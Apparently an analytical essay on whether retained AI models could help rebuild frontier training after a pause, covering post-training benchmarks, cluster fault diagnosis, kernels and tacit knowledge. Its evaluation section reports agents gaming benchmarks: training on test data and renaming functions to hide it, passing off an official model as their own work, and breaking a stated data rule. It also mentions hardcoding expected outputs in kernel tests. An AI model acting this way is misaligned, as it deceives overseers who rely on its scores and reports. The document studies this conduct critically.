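PostTrainBench, which Rank and colleagues built, gives agents less to start from. An agent receives one of four small base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and one of seven benchmarks on which to improve it. The agent has ten hours on a single H100 chip and may use the web, but it gets no starter code, training data or human help.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Google's Gemma-3-4B better at programming. It found a dataset, wrote a training script that filtered out likely test questions, and started training on about 203,000 examples, but the job timed out after nearly six hours. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a shorter run, found a missing configuration file that was stopping the evaluation, and used its remaining time for another round. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, for $4.62 in model fees.

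The overall score weights each benchmark in proportion to 1 / (official score − base score), where the official score belongs to the version that the base model's own developer post-trained. A point therefore counts for more on tests where even the developers gained little. A point in competition mathematics is worth about three times as much as one in function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly formed command for a piece of software. The best agent in the paper was Claude Opus 4.6. These are its average scores over the four models, in percent:

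| Benchmark | Untrained base model | Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
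| Weighted overall score | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The same base models reach 18.1% without any training if the prompt includes a few worked examples, so 23.2% is less impressive than the comparison with 7.5% suggests. Rank and colleagues think an agent could reach around 30% just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers properly. Going further would probably take reinforcement learning or training on a stronger model's answers.

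On a few narrow tasks, models trained by agents beat the official versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scores 67%. SmolLM3-3B reached 91%, compared with 84% for its official version. However, Google was making a general assistant, while the agent had to train only one skill and could ignore the effects on others.

Nearly all the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and always as a second step. Public tutorials and code cover supervised fine-tuning better than any other method, so the agents' preference for it is consistent with models recalling common practice.

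These scores are for models from late 2025 and early 2026, and they were rising fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 9.9% about six months before Opus 4.6. The scores also depend heavily on the harness. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's harness and 7.7% in an open-source one. Epoch AI, a research group that charts the benchmark's public leaderboard, lists the harness with each score.

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave the agents instructions and scripts based on the habits of experienced engineers. The agent had to check how a benchmark grades answers before preparing data for it, try a small run before a large one, stick to one training program, and write up each attempt before planning the next. On PostTrainBench, this raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2% to 26.9%, and that of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 12.1% to 19.6%. The gain for GPT-5.4 could be partly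 luck, because Rank and colleagues had measured the same model and harness at 20.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs. The gain for DeepSeek is harder to put down to chance.

GPT-5.4 could probably have written much of this advice itself if asked, but it did not reliably follow the advice when working alone. In a smaller set of trials, removing only the training instructions cut the score from 32.6% to 20.2%, which is lower than the agent scored with no instructions at all. So the second premise of the repository argument, that models hold the knowledge, can be true even if the third, that they can turn it into a working pipeline, is only partly true. Engineers could write such a manual with little effort before a pause disperses them, and it might help weaker models most. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes training a model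 on records of agents' post-training work until the skill is in its weights, so that it doesn't need the manual.

Reinforcement learning is harder to set up than fine-tuning, because the model being trained must attempt tasks over many steps while other software executes its commands, scores the results and updates the weights. In Singularity-Bench, AI agents built such a system from a minimal framework to train a 30-billion-weight model as a coding agent. Before this training, the model solved 38.4% of the tasks. Miles, a system built by experts, raised this to 53.9%, and the system built by Opus 5.5 raised it to 53.3%. The systems built by GPT-6.1 Sol and the older Opus 5 came close as well, and the differences between all three and Miles are small enough to be due to chance.

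The eight agents with open-weight models did much worse. Seven produced gains too small to distinguish from noise, and the eighth damaged the model. Some lost their updates because the changes were so small that a low-precision number format rounded them away. In other runs, reloaded settings held the learning rate at an early value, or the agent trained part of the model and then failed to export it. Mistakes like these can occur without an error message.

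### Evaluation

*Trains but Doesn't Learn* (Ding and Zhan, 2026) tested four agents on fine-tuning and delivering models of 8 to 70 billion weights. The paper describes a run that "trains but does not learn", in which the error falls and every indicator looks healthy, but the finished model is no better than the one the agent started with. It calls this the central silent failure. An experienced engineer has seen this before and knows to compare the new model with the old one, but a team of beginners might accept the healthy indicators and move on to a bigger run.

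Agents also have trouble running evaluation commands, though these failures are easy to notice. In the *AutoTrainess* trials, 7.6% of evaluation commands failed when the agent had the full set of instructions, and 22.8% failed when Yu and colleagues removed the instructions about evaluation.

Cheating that produces a good score is harder to notice. In PostTrainBench, an AI judge that read the agents' code flagged 23 cases of contaminated training data among five of the later agents. Opus 4.6, the best performer, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case it renamed the functions in test problems to make the copying harder to spot. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times in its training data. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of the model as its own work. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in a ten-hour run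 that the rules barred it from generating data with OpenAI's models, but used them to generate data about four and a half hours later.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max also trained repeatedly on the function-calling test, which casts some doubt on its 89% score there. A public copy of the test has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions. Any run the judge flags is given the untrained model's score, so the 89% should come from a clean run, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can err.

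Cheating by agents matters more for a restart than for a benchmark, because test scores are the main way an inexperienced team could find out whether a retained model had trained its successor well. Those scores are less useful if the same agent does the training and the testing. Zhou and colleagues had agents attack their benchmark to find ways of cheating, and built defenses that caught every attack they tried. A restart team would need somebody who could do the same for its own tests.

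### From small jobs to a restart

These jobs are tiny by the standards of the companies a pause would stop, and far smaller than even a modest commercial project. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes how the company used Miles to train a 27-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning, raising its score on a hard test of long computer tasks from 5.6% to 12.0%.

| Job | Hardware and time | Chip-hours |
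|---|---|---|
| One PostTrainBench run | 1 H100 for 10 hours | 10 |
| Pre-training in Singularity-Bench | 4 GB300s for 12 hours | 48 |
| Reinforcement learning for DaisyRose-27B | 144 H200s for 18 days | about 62,000 |
| A pre-training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10,000 chips for 17 days | about 4 million |

The comparison is rough because the chips differ in speed, but the gaps are too wide for that to matter much. The agents also lost little chip time when they had to try again. Opus 4.5 lost six hours on one chip when it picked too much data, and the same mistake on 10,000 chips would be very expensive.

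A large project needs many agents working together, and the evidence on how well models do this is mixed. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test of serving a large model, this time requiring each agent to delegate at least five tasks to copies of itself. Simulated income per chip-hour rose from $7.31 to $10.32 for Opus 5.5, which gave its copies chips to test their work on. It fell from $9.70 to $2.09 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which kept the chips to itself and delegated small fixes to the starting code. When working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol had rebuilt the whole system.

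Every job also came with a clear target. Agents do less well when they have to judge whether a plan is working. *RSI-Prime* (2026) cites a finding by Lim and others that agents can repair their code and rerun training many times but rarely change their first strategy in response to the results. A first strategy taken from a well-tested recipe may be good enough, at least until something happens that the recipe does not cover.

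In other ways the benchmarks are harder than a restart would be. Much of the debate about AI improving itself is about whether agents can come up with new ideas, and Prime Intellect's agents mostly could not. A group trying to get back to where the field stood before a pause would need new ideas much less. By METR's figures, importing and adapting existing methods would alone have made the speedrun model train about 20 times faster, compared with the total speedup of 31 times.

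METR also warns that solutions may already be in the models' training data, which makes it hard to credit agents with discovering them. This hardly weakens the repository argument, which is that the models have absorbed what people knew. But the public record has gaps. Nathan Lambert, who runs the AI research organization Trillium Labs, says the open literature on post-training has "a lot of empty space" (Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*).

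Marin, an open project, gives some idea of how much can be done with public knowledge. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Marin's Snowball model, trained on ten trillion tokens, is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The paper adds that public software for reinforcement learning is less mature than what frontier labs use, and that very little good reinforcement learning data is available. Some of the gap must also come from Marin's smaller budget.

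The strength of the retained models matters a lot. In Singularity-Bench, agents with proprietary models averaged 1.01, on a scale where the human systems score 1, and agents with open-weight models averaged 0.53. Open-weight models are the most certain to survive a pause. On this evidence, they could help a new team with parts of the work, but the team would have to catch many mistakes.

### A closed-book test

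PostTrainBench agents found their datasets on the web, and Prime Intellect's agents took their best ideas from other people's public code. A restart team could probably do the same, since most of the web would survive a pause. But because the agents used these outside sources, their results do not show how much of the expertise is in the models themselves. To measure that, an experimenter would have to test the models without those sources.

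*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Zhou et al., 2026) partly removes web access. Its agents, which select training data, can reach Hugging Face's public models and datasets but nothing else online, and most of the training pipeline is fixed. Even with no network connection, agents would still have a good deal of expertise available in the software already installed on the machine. Singularity-Bench, for example, supplied nanoGPT for pre-training and, for mid-training, Megatron-LM, a mature training program that contains years of other engineers' decisions. A strict test would leave the agents only a programming language, the basic software for running the chips and the manufacturer's manuals. Giving the public training programs back to a second group would then show how much those programs help.

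Human help is the hardest thing to withhold fairly. Staff watched over Prime Intellect's agents, and a human shares the credit for each of METR's four records. A real restart would have people too, but not experts. The natural subjects are therefore good programmers who have never trained a large model, much as Livermore chose physicists who had never designed a bomb for the Nth Country Experiment. Some teams would have a retained model and some would not, and a team of experienced engineers would do the same job for comparison. If *T* is the time each kind of team takes to reach a target, then

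share of the lost expertise recovered = (*T* without model − *T* with model) / (*T* without model − *T* experts)

Suppose the experts need two months, beginners on their own need twelve, and beginners with a model need four. The model has then saved eight of the ten months lost by not having the experts, or 80%. The experimenters would also have to count the failed runs, because a team with few chips may not have enough computing time for many.

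The final tests should be secret, and people outside the team should run them. The job should use enough chips for long enough that some hardware fails during the run. At least one group should have an open-weight model, since a pause might leave nothing better available. All this would cost little by the standards of AI development. Rank and colleagues put the rent of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour. At that price, giving each of nine teams as many chip-hours as RadixArk used would cost about $1.5 million in total.

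## Whether models can find faults in training infrastructure

A frontier training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, far more than the small jobs in most tests of agents, and something breaks every few hours. Few people outside the large AI companies have had much practice at finding the fault and restarting the run. A new team without this skill could have good training code and still waste much of its time on the cluster.

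### What goes wrong on thousands of chips

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count, sorting about 55,000 incidents from three months of language-model training at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance ran 778,135 jobs in that time, so most of the jobs must have been small.

| What happened | Incidents | Share |
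|---|---|---|
| Error from the software that runs the AI chips | 19,968 | 36.1% |
| Ordinary processor overloaded or out of memory | 11,662 | 21.1% |
| Disk or file storage problem | 5,082 | 9.2% |
| Network error | 1,599 | 2.9% |
| Other failure with a clear error | 1,376 | 2.5% |
| Job stalled | 5,506 | 9.9% |
| Job slowed down | 442 | 0.8% |
| Invalid numbers in the calculation | 148 | 0.3% |
| Engineers stopped the job to change code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |

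The usual reference for failures in a single large run is Meta's training of the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which used 16,384 H100 chips for 54 days. Wan and colleagues quote its failure rate as one every 2.78 hours, which comes to about 466 over the whole run.

Most failures produce an error message. Monitoring software detects them in about a minute, and ByteDance usually needs another 2 to 15 minutes to find the machine responsible. Stalls take longer because when one chip stops, the rest wait for it, and the job writes nothing to its logs until the communication software times out after 30 or 60 minutes.

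A damaged chip can also return a wrong number without an error message. Because the chips combine their results before updating the weights, one bad value can spread to every copy of the model. Sometimes the damage shows up as NaN ("not a number"), which a computer records for an impossible calculation such as zero divided by zero. In other cases the loss, or average error, suddenly jumps. ByteDance's software treats a fivefold increase as a warning. But a jump can also come from a bad batch of data or a poorly chosen setting, and engineers may then change the settings or skip the batch.

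It is hard to tell the cause of a failure from its symptom alone. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 chips, ByteDance traced 21 of 26 stalls to the infrastructure and the other five to its engineers' code. For illegal memory access, another common error, the code was the cause in 41 of 62 cases.

### One fault from symptom to repair

One ByteDance job stalled while it was evaluating the model it was training. The diagnosis went like this:

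| Step | What it took |
|---|---|
| The job stopped making progress and gave no explanation | Monitoring data |
| Software collected a stack trace from every process, listing the functions it was in the middle of running | Access to the running job |
| The software grouped identical traces and found that the unusual ones belonged to a set of six machines | Logs and knowledge of how the job was divided up |
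| The system removed all six machines, brought in spares and restarted training | Spare machines |
| Stress tests over several days found defective computing cores in two of the six | Experiments on the hardware |

After that, a technician would have to repair or replace the two machines. A language model could do the work in the first four rows, since it consists of reading text and issuing commands. But ByteDance did that work with ordinary software, and training resumed days before anyone knew the cause. The company removes a few healthy machines along with the bad ones because thousands of chips would sit idle during an exact diagnosis. Removing extra machines makes the job easier for a retained model too, provided the team has spares, which a secret project with barely enough chips might not.

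Silent numerical errors require experiments much earlier. If the standard hardware tests find nothing, and neither restarting the job nor undoing recent code changes helps, ByteDance replays a smaller version of the job on groups of machines. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, for example, the engineers first run it on six groups of four neighbors. They then regroup the machines by the remainder when their numbers are divided by six and run it again. If the group containing machines 12 to 15 fails the first time and the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails the second, they suspect machine 13, because it is the only one in both groups.

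With *n* groups of *m* machines each, the faulty machine *x* is the one for which

⌊*x*/*m*⌋ = *a* and *x* mod *n* = *b*

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of the groups that failed. The answer is unique if *m* is no larger than *n*, so two rounds are also enough for 1,200 machines in 40 groups of 30. The method assumes that only one machine is bad, which Wan and colleagues say is usual, and that the fault reappears each time.

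In 19 jobs that each ran on at least 9,600 chips, only 1.23% of failures needed a replay. Removing a machine that the monitoring had already flagged fixed 32.5% of failures, retrying fixed 22.7%, and undoing a code change fixed 9.2%. A beginner with a good checklist could handle many of these, and the checklist can be a program kept as a file through the pause.

### Bugs from inside OpenAI

OpenAI tested models on harder problems with OpenAI-Proof Q&A. Models had to explain the causes of real bottlenecks at the company, using its code and records. Each bottleneck had delayed a major project by at least a day. Models solved very few of the problems in 2025, and the test was often cited as evidence that AI could not yet replace experienced engineers. OpenAI retired it in July 2026 after finding that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test's conditions, so the low scores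 are weaker evidence of the models' limits than they seemed.

The replacement uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a score of 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. OpenAI considered this too low to indicate a High capability for AI self-improvement, one of the ratings in its safety framework. Two months later it gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The rating covers more than debugging, but the newer model is unlikely to be worse at it.

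This is the best evidence that retained models could take over a good part of fault-finding. The bugs are from a frontier company, and they were hard for people who knew the code. The result also fits Anthropic's account of Claude diagnosing crashes in the company's training jobs. But OpenAI chose bugs that somebody had already solved, and it notes that many require searching through a lot of information without building new infrastructure. OpenAI also runs a small pre-training test, and says that doing well on it does not show an ability to "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs".

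### Failures in cloud systems

The public tests closest to this work are about cloud services, in which programs on many machines work together to answer users' requests. An agent has to find the root cause of a failure, the fault that set off the other symptoms. OpenRCA, an early benchmark, has 335 real failures and 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model at first solved about 11% of them, even with an agent built for the purpose. Scores on newer tests are higher but still modest. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) cites a result from Artificial Analysis and IBM in which frontier models scored below 50% on ITBench-AA, a test of company IT work.

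*DistDebug-Bench* (2026) collects 120 incidents from 11 distributed systems and gives some idea of how hard it is to find the faults behind them. In 68% of the incidents, the report does not mention the faulty piece of code, and in 63% there is no usable stack trace from inside the system. Almost half the causes involve more than one block of code.

Agents can also name the right component without understanding the failure. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 agent runs and found that agents that answered correctly often gave an incomplete account of how the fault had spread. In unsuccessful runs, agents tended to move away from the affected services or fail to use decisive evidence they already had. A tool that guards against common mistakes raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, so some of the weakness is in the harness. Some is probably in the models too. *How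 Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a study that ran five models on all of OpenRCA and found that the most common kinds of failure persisted in the stronger models and that better prompts alone did not eliminate them.

Training clusters are in one respect easier to diagnose than cloud services, because thousands of machines do nearly the same thing at the same time and a faulty one tends to look different from its neighbors. The parts of a cloud service do different jobs, so an unusual reading may be normal for that part. *SIGMA* (2025) describes language-model agents that use this similarity between machines to isolate faults in a live training cluster. The system treats the agents' final diagnosis as a hypothesis that still needs checking. Other agents write new detection rules, so that a costly model does not have to read all the data every time.

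Conventional tools also use the structure of a training run. *Mycroft* (2025) traces how the chips' messages depend on each other, and in 60% of cases it finds the faulty chip within 20 seconds. If tools like this still work after the pause, a retained model would mainly have to handle the faults they miss.

### Writing fast code for chips

Some faults come from kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chips. Engineers write their own kernels because general-purpose ones waste time, and a team that restarts on different chips may need many new ones. (Chips designed after a retained model's training are a separate problem.)

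KernelBench, the standard test, has 250 tasks at three levels of difficulty. A model must replace code written in PyTorch, the usual programming library for AI, with a faster kernel that gives the same results. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) explains the scoring:

fast*ₚ* = share of kernels that are correct and more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch

By 2026, AI systems were close to the maximum score on the middle level. In a comparison in *LLM4LLM* (2026), a system called STARK got every kernel right, and all of them ran faster than PyTorch, with an average speedup of 2.69 times. Another system, QiMeng-Kernel, got 99% right, but in its better set of results only 12% were more than twice as fast as PyTorch.

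These scores somewhat overstate the systems' ability. *FastKernels* (2026) notes that KernelBench uses an earlier generation of models, such as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Models can also cheat by writing the expected outputs of a fixed test into the code. *D2K-Bench* (2026) lists about a dozen successors to KernelBench, many of them meant to fix such problems. *SOL-ExecBench* compares each kernel with the fastest speed the hardware allows, and *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) takes its tasks from production workloads. *FastKernels* assembles kernels into complete models and finds that combining them affects the results.

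OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra performs strongly on a private test of kernel writing for OpenAI's own chips, with reference materials supplied. So kernel writing looks like one of the more replaceable skills, at least when such materials are available. The risk for a large training run is a kernel that passes its tests and fails later. Wan and colleagues give the example of kernels that mishandle text of varying length, which is one cause of illegal memory access.

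### What a wrong diagnosis costs

In these benchmarks, the agent investigates an incident that has already ended, and a wrong answer only lowers its score. On a live run, acting on a wrong answer means another restart, and the fault remains. Some faults appear only at full scale. Wan and colleagues found that changes to training code can introduce errors that small tests do not detect, so a team could not reproduce every problem on a few chips.

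The delay can be estimated roughly. If a run works for *F* hours between failures and takes *R* hours to recover from each one, then

productive share of time = *F* / (*F* + *R*)

If failures increase in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 10,000 chips would fail about every 4.5 hours at Meta's rate. ByteDance reports the recovery times below for particular problems: a restart alone, a stall that engineers diagnosed by hand, and a silent error that took more than eight hours of stress testing. The last column applies each recovery time to every failure in a run that would take 17 days without interruptions.

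| Time to recover | Productive share | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 96% | 18 days |
| 1.5 hours | 75% | 23 days |
| 8 hours | 36% | 47 days |

ByteDance kept a three-month job on 9,600 chips productive 97% of the time. A team that needed eight hours to fix each failure would fall far short of that, but would still finish its own run in under seven weeks. This estimate leaves out work lost since the last checkpoint, and chips that had aged through a pause would probably fail more often. Even so, slow repairs matter less than one might expect when the breakout time is supposed to be two or three years.

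Faults that nobody notices are worse. If a silent error spoiled the weights and the team found out a week later, the team would have to go back to an old checkpoint and throw away 1.68 million chip-hours. At the H100 rent used earlier, $2.50 to $3 an hour, that is $4.2 million to $5 million. If the team never found out, it might finish on time with a bad model.

### Learning during the run

Supporters of the repository argument can reply that a retained model doesn't have to know the answers in advance, because it can read the new logs, try a fix and see whether it works. Large runs offer practice at this. ByteDance restarted one job on 1,000 chips 28 times in ten days, including restarts for changes that engineers wanted to make.

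*Plumbline* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses failed training jobs. It starts from the records that the failed job left on every chip, forms a hypothesis and narrows it from the whole run to a line of code. At each level it chooses the test that needs the least computing and could still prove the hypothesis wrong, such as running one operation on an ordinary processor. It reruns the failed job only at the end, with a single change, to confirm the cause or the fix. Each diagnosis also adds a check that will catch the same problem next time, so the team's knowledge builds up in software.

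Intermittent faults make searching by replay expensive. If a bad chip gives a wrong result in only half of the replays, ByteDance's two-round search succeeds a quarter of the time. Running each round four times raises the chance to 88%, because the team then misses the fault in a round only if all four replays go well. If each of the eight replays takes half an hour on 10,000 chips, the search uses 40,000 chip-hours, or $100,000 to $120,000. That is about 1% of a run of 4 million chip-hours. A team could afford this occasionally, but not for every failure.

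Practice also helps least with the rarest faults. If 1.23% of failures needed a replay, as at ByteDance, a run with as many failures as Llama 3's would have about six such failures, possibly with different causes. When *Plumbline*'s agent runs out of hypotheses that a single job could test, it hands the decision to a human reviewer. After a long pause, that reviewer might never have seen a large run.

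## Whether a model can carry judgement that was never written down

An experienced engineer can sometimes tell that a training run is in trouble before they can say why. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argues in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that much human knowledge is like this. Cyclists keep their balance without knowing how, and may believe a wrong explanation. People recognize a face at a glance, but their description of it would fit millions of others. Klaus Fuchs, the spy who passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognized the man only from a film of him walking.

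Polanyi accepted that people can put some of this knowledge into words by studying it carefully. But a learner who has mastered the separate movements of a skill still has to find the knack of combining them. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but then have to learn to recognize it in patients.

Unwritten judgement is less of an obstacle for language models than it was for older software. Programmers had to write the rules for older software, so they could not give it a skill that nobody could put into words. A language model learns from examples, as a medical student does, and nobody can list the rules it ends up with either. So the weights could contain unwritten judgement if the training data included enough examples of it.

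### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational knowledge stays unwritten because somebody is keeping it secret or because an expert doesn't realize what the learner needs to be told. Somatic knowledge is in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living or working there. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can do much of the baking, but deciding how much variation in the finished product is acceptable takes a shared sense of what people want from it. He thinks people could in principle put the relational and somatic kinds into words, but sees no way at present to do so for the collective kind.

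His best-known case is a laser that scientists were learning to build in the early 1970s. According to *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026), people working from the circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers did not work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept one wire short, which was essential, but a builder could copy the habit without knowing that. The explanation appeared in the written literature later.

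The three kinds usually occur together, including in AI training. Choosing which small experiment to trust is probably mostly relational. A team may have learned which tests on a small model predict what a large model will do. Somebody could write this down in a sentence, but nobody does, because the company wants to keep it secret or everyone in the room already knows it.

Knowing which anomaly to ignore is partly relational too, if the team has seen the same jump in the error several times and it always went away. It is partly collective because the team shares a sense of how clean a run needs to be. Deciding to abandon a run relies more on collective knowledge, because it depends on what else the chips could be used for and how good a model must be to be worth finishing. Somatic knowledge matters to the technicians who handle the machines, but hardly at all to the engineers.

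### What the written record leaves out

Collins and Thorne argue that language models lack access to the conversations in which experts form their judgement. Collins once sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of the physicists admitted that it looked professional, but they decided not to study it because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the style seemed wrong, and the journal's authors mostly cited each other. Physicists learn to weigh such signs by spending years among other physicists. A model has only the written literature, although Collins and Thorne concede that the statistics of that literature might lead a model to a similar judgement.

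They also claim that models seem to get cleverer because people have written more down. This is hard to reconcile with recent models' success on private problems like OpenAI's research bugs, whose solutions were not on the web.

The argument from conversation is strongest for collective knowledge, but a restart might not need all of that knowledge. Much of it concerns what a particular company or field regards as good work. A secret project after a pause would have its own budget and standards, and might accept a clumsy, wasteful run that an established lab would have stopped.

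A more practical problem is that people seldom write about their failures. Someone who tries twenty changes to a training recipe and finds one that helps will usually write about only that one. A model trained on the paper learns nothing about the other nineteen, whereas an experienced engineer's judgement comes largely from having seen things fail.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how useful such records are. They collected 2,653 training and inference experiments, including ones that made the result worse, and asked models to predict the effect of a proposed change before anyone tested it. The table gives results for a language model with 100 million weights. A rank correlation of 1 means the predictions put all the changes in the right order, and 0 means they were no help.

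| Model making the predictions | Past records supplied | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | None | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning effort | None | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | Same project | 0.89 |
| Mistral Large 3, the weakest of 13 models with records | Same project | 0.64 |

The records helped Opus 5 much more than extra reasoning did, and with them the weakest model did about as well as Opus 5 did without them. Records from other projects helped less, but still raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 across five small pre-training projects.

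These results support the objection that models lack knowledge of failures, but they also suggest a cheap remedy, which is to store a file of experiment records with the weights during a pause. The experiments used 171,862 chip-hours, which would cost $430,000 to $516,000 at the H100 rents used earlier. A company's own archive would be far larger. However, none of the pre-training experiments involved a model with more than 190 million weights, so they are weak evidence about judgement at full scale.

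### How unwritten knowledge could reach the weights

Software engineers leave more traces than laser builders did. A code repository records each change to a setting, often with a note on the reason, so a change that somebody reversed two days later leaves a record of a small failure. Engineers also argue in chat messages, and the logs show what happened next. Collins and Thorne treat emails and texts between people who know each other as a continuation of conversation. If they are right, a team's chat history contains some of the talk that they say models lack. Public models were trained on only the public part of this material, but models trained on a company's private records could have had access to much more. People could always have written relational knowledge down, and sometimes did, in places that nobody thinks of as publications. These traces should therefore convey it fairly well,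 but they convey collective knowledge only in fragments.

Many texts together can also contain a pattern that none of them states. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assumes that human researchers build their intuitions from such patterns in earlier work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model could do the same. They gave it pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked which had performed better. GPT-4.1 chose correctly about half the time. After training on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool for looking up earlier papers, it chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

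The model reached its 77% after training on outcomes alone. When Wen and colleagues trained it on written explanations leading to the correct answers, it scored 48%. The explanations were the model's own and probably poor, so this does not prove that good ones would be useless. But the successful version learned to pick winners without being told what they had in common, which is close to what Polanyi described. In Collins's terms, the knowledge was relational, because it was scattered across thousands of papers and nobody had put it together.

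The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so GPT-4.1 probably drew on what it already knew about AI research. Even the losing ideas in these pairs were good enough to appear in a paper, so the pairs contain little about attempts that people gave up on in the first week.

Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from practice. Training rewards attempts that score well, without anyone having to explain why they worked. A model could learn this way that a certain library fails silently under certain settings, even if no document mentions it. This is the closest a program comes to learning as a person learns to ride a bicycle, and it can teach relational knowledge that was never written down. It doesn't teach collective knowledge directly, because the people who wrote the scoring rule have already decided what counts as good.

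The difficulty is that practising on large training runs costs too much. The experiments that Wang and colleagues collected averaged about 65 chip-hours each. Ten thousand attempts of that size would cost $1.6 million to $1.9 million, which is affordable, but ten thousand attempts at a pre-training run of 4 million chip-hours would cost at least $100 billion. Wang and colleagues mention two attempts to get around this. AutoLLMResearch trains agents on cheap experiments so that they can configure expensive ones, and WMRL rewards an agent according to another model's prediction of the result. But an agent trained on predictions can only learn judgement that the predicting model already has. Like bomb designers under a test ban, models would have little chance to practise the decisions that arise only at full size.

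### Models and experts at choosing experiments

Researchers call the ability to pick promising problems and experiments "taste", and several studies have tried to measure it. Wen and colleagues compared their trained system with 25 specialists in language-model research. On 45 pairs of ideas, the system chose the winner 64.4% of the time, and the majority vote of five specialists did so 48.9% of the time. The system's lead is not secure, because it amounts to only seven pairs and the best specialist on each topic averaged 60%. It is more surprising that the specialists' majority vote did only about as well as chance. They spent only about nine minutes on each pair and were judging other people's ideas, whereas an engineer deciding about a run may have been watching it for weeks. Even so, some of the specialists whom a pause would disperse may be worse at predicting results than they believe.

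Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, made the comparison with real experiments. They wrote eight new AI research problems and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each expert or model described experiments in words, and a separate agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and reported the results. This removed differences in programming skill. Everyone had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. The measure was

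compute multiplier = chip-hours the best expert needed for a given score / chip-hours the model needed for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half as much computing as the best expert on each problem. An average run also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have risen much more slowly, so the recent gains are mostly in reaching a good result sooner.

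Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, reported less favourable results. Six models read seven recent papers, proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them before seeing any results. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and a panel of models judged 194 of them to be sound, valuable and new. But Kanke found no evidence that an agent's top choice was better than the first experiment it had written down. The agents' forecasts were also no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had not searched the literature or seen the code. Kanke compared the agents only with other models, and people might have ranked the experiments no better.

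The two findings fit together fairly well. *TasteVal* shows the model each result before it chooses the next experiment, while *rTaste* makes it choose before seeing any. Models seem to be better at learning from results than at predicting them.

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, supports the same conclusion. An agent wrote 15 candidate programs at each step, and a model decided which one to run. Choosing at random gave a final score of 0.684, and running all 15 and keeping the best gave 0.748. A model that chose by reading the candidates reached 0.711, which is 42% of the way from random choice to running all 15. When the model could run small pilot experiments first, it reached 0.729, or 70% of the way. Both versions needed about 15 hours to match what random choice achieved in 24. The model was Qwen3.6-27B, which is open-weight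 and small by current standards, so this much judgement would very likely survive a pause.

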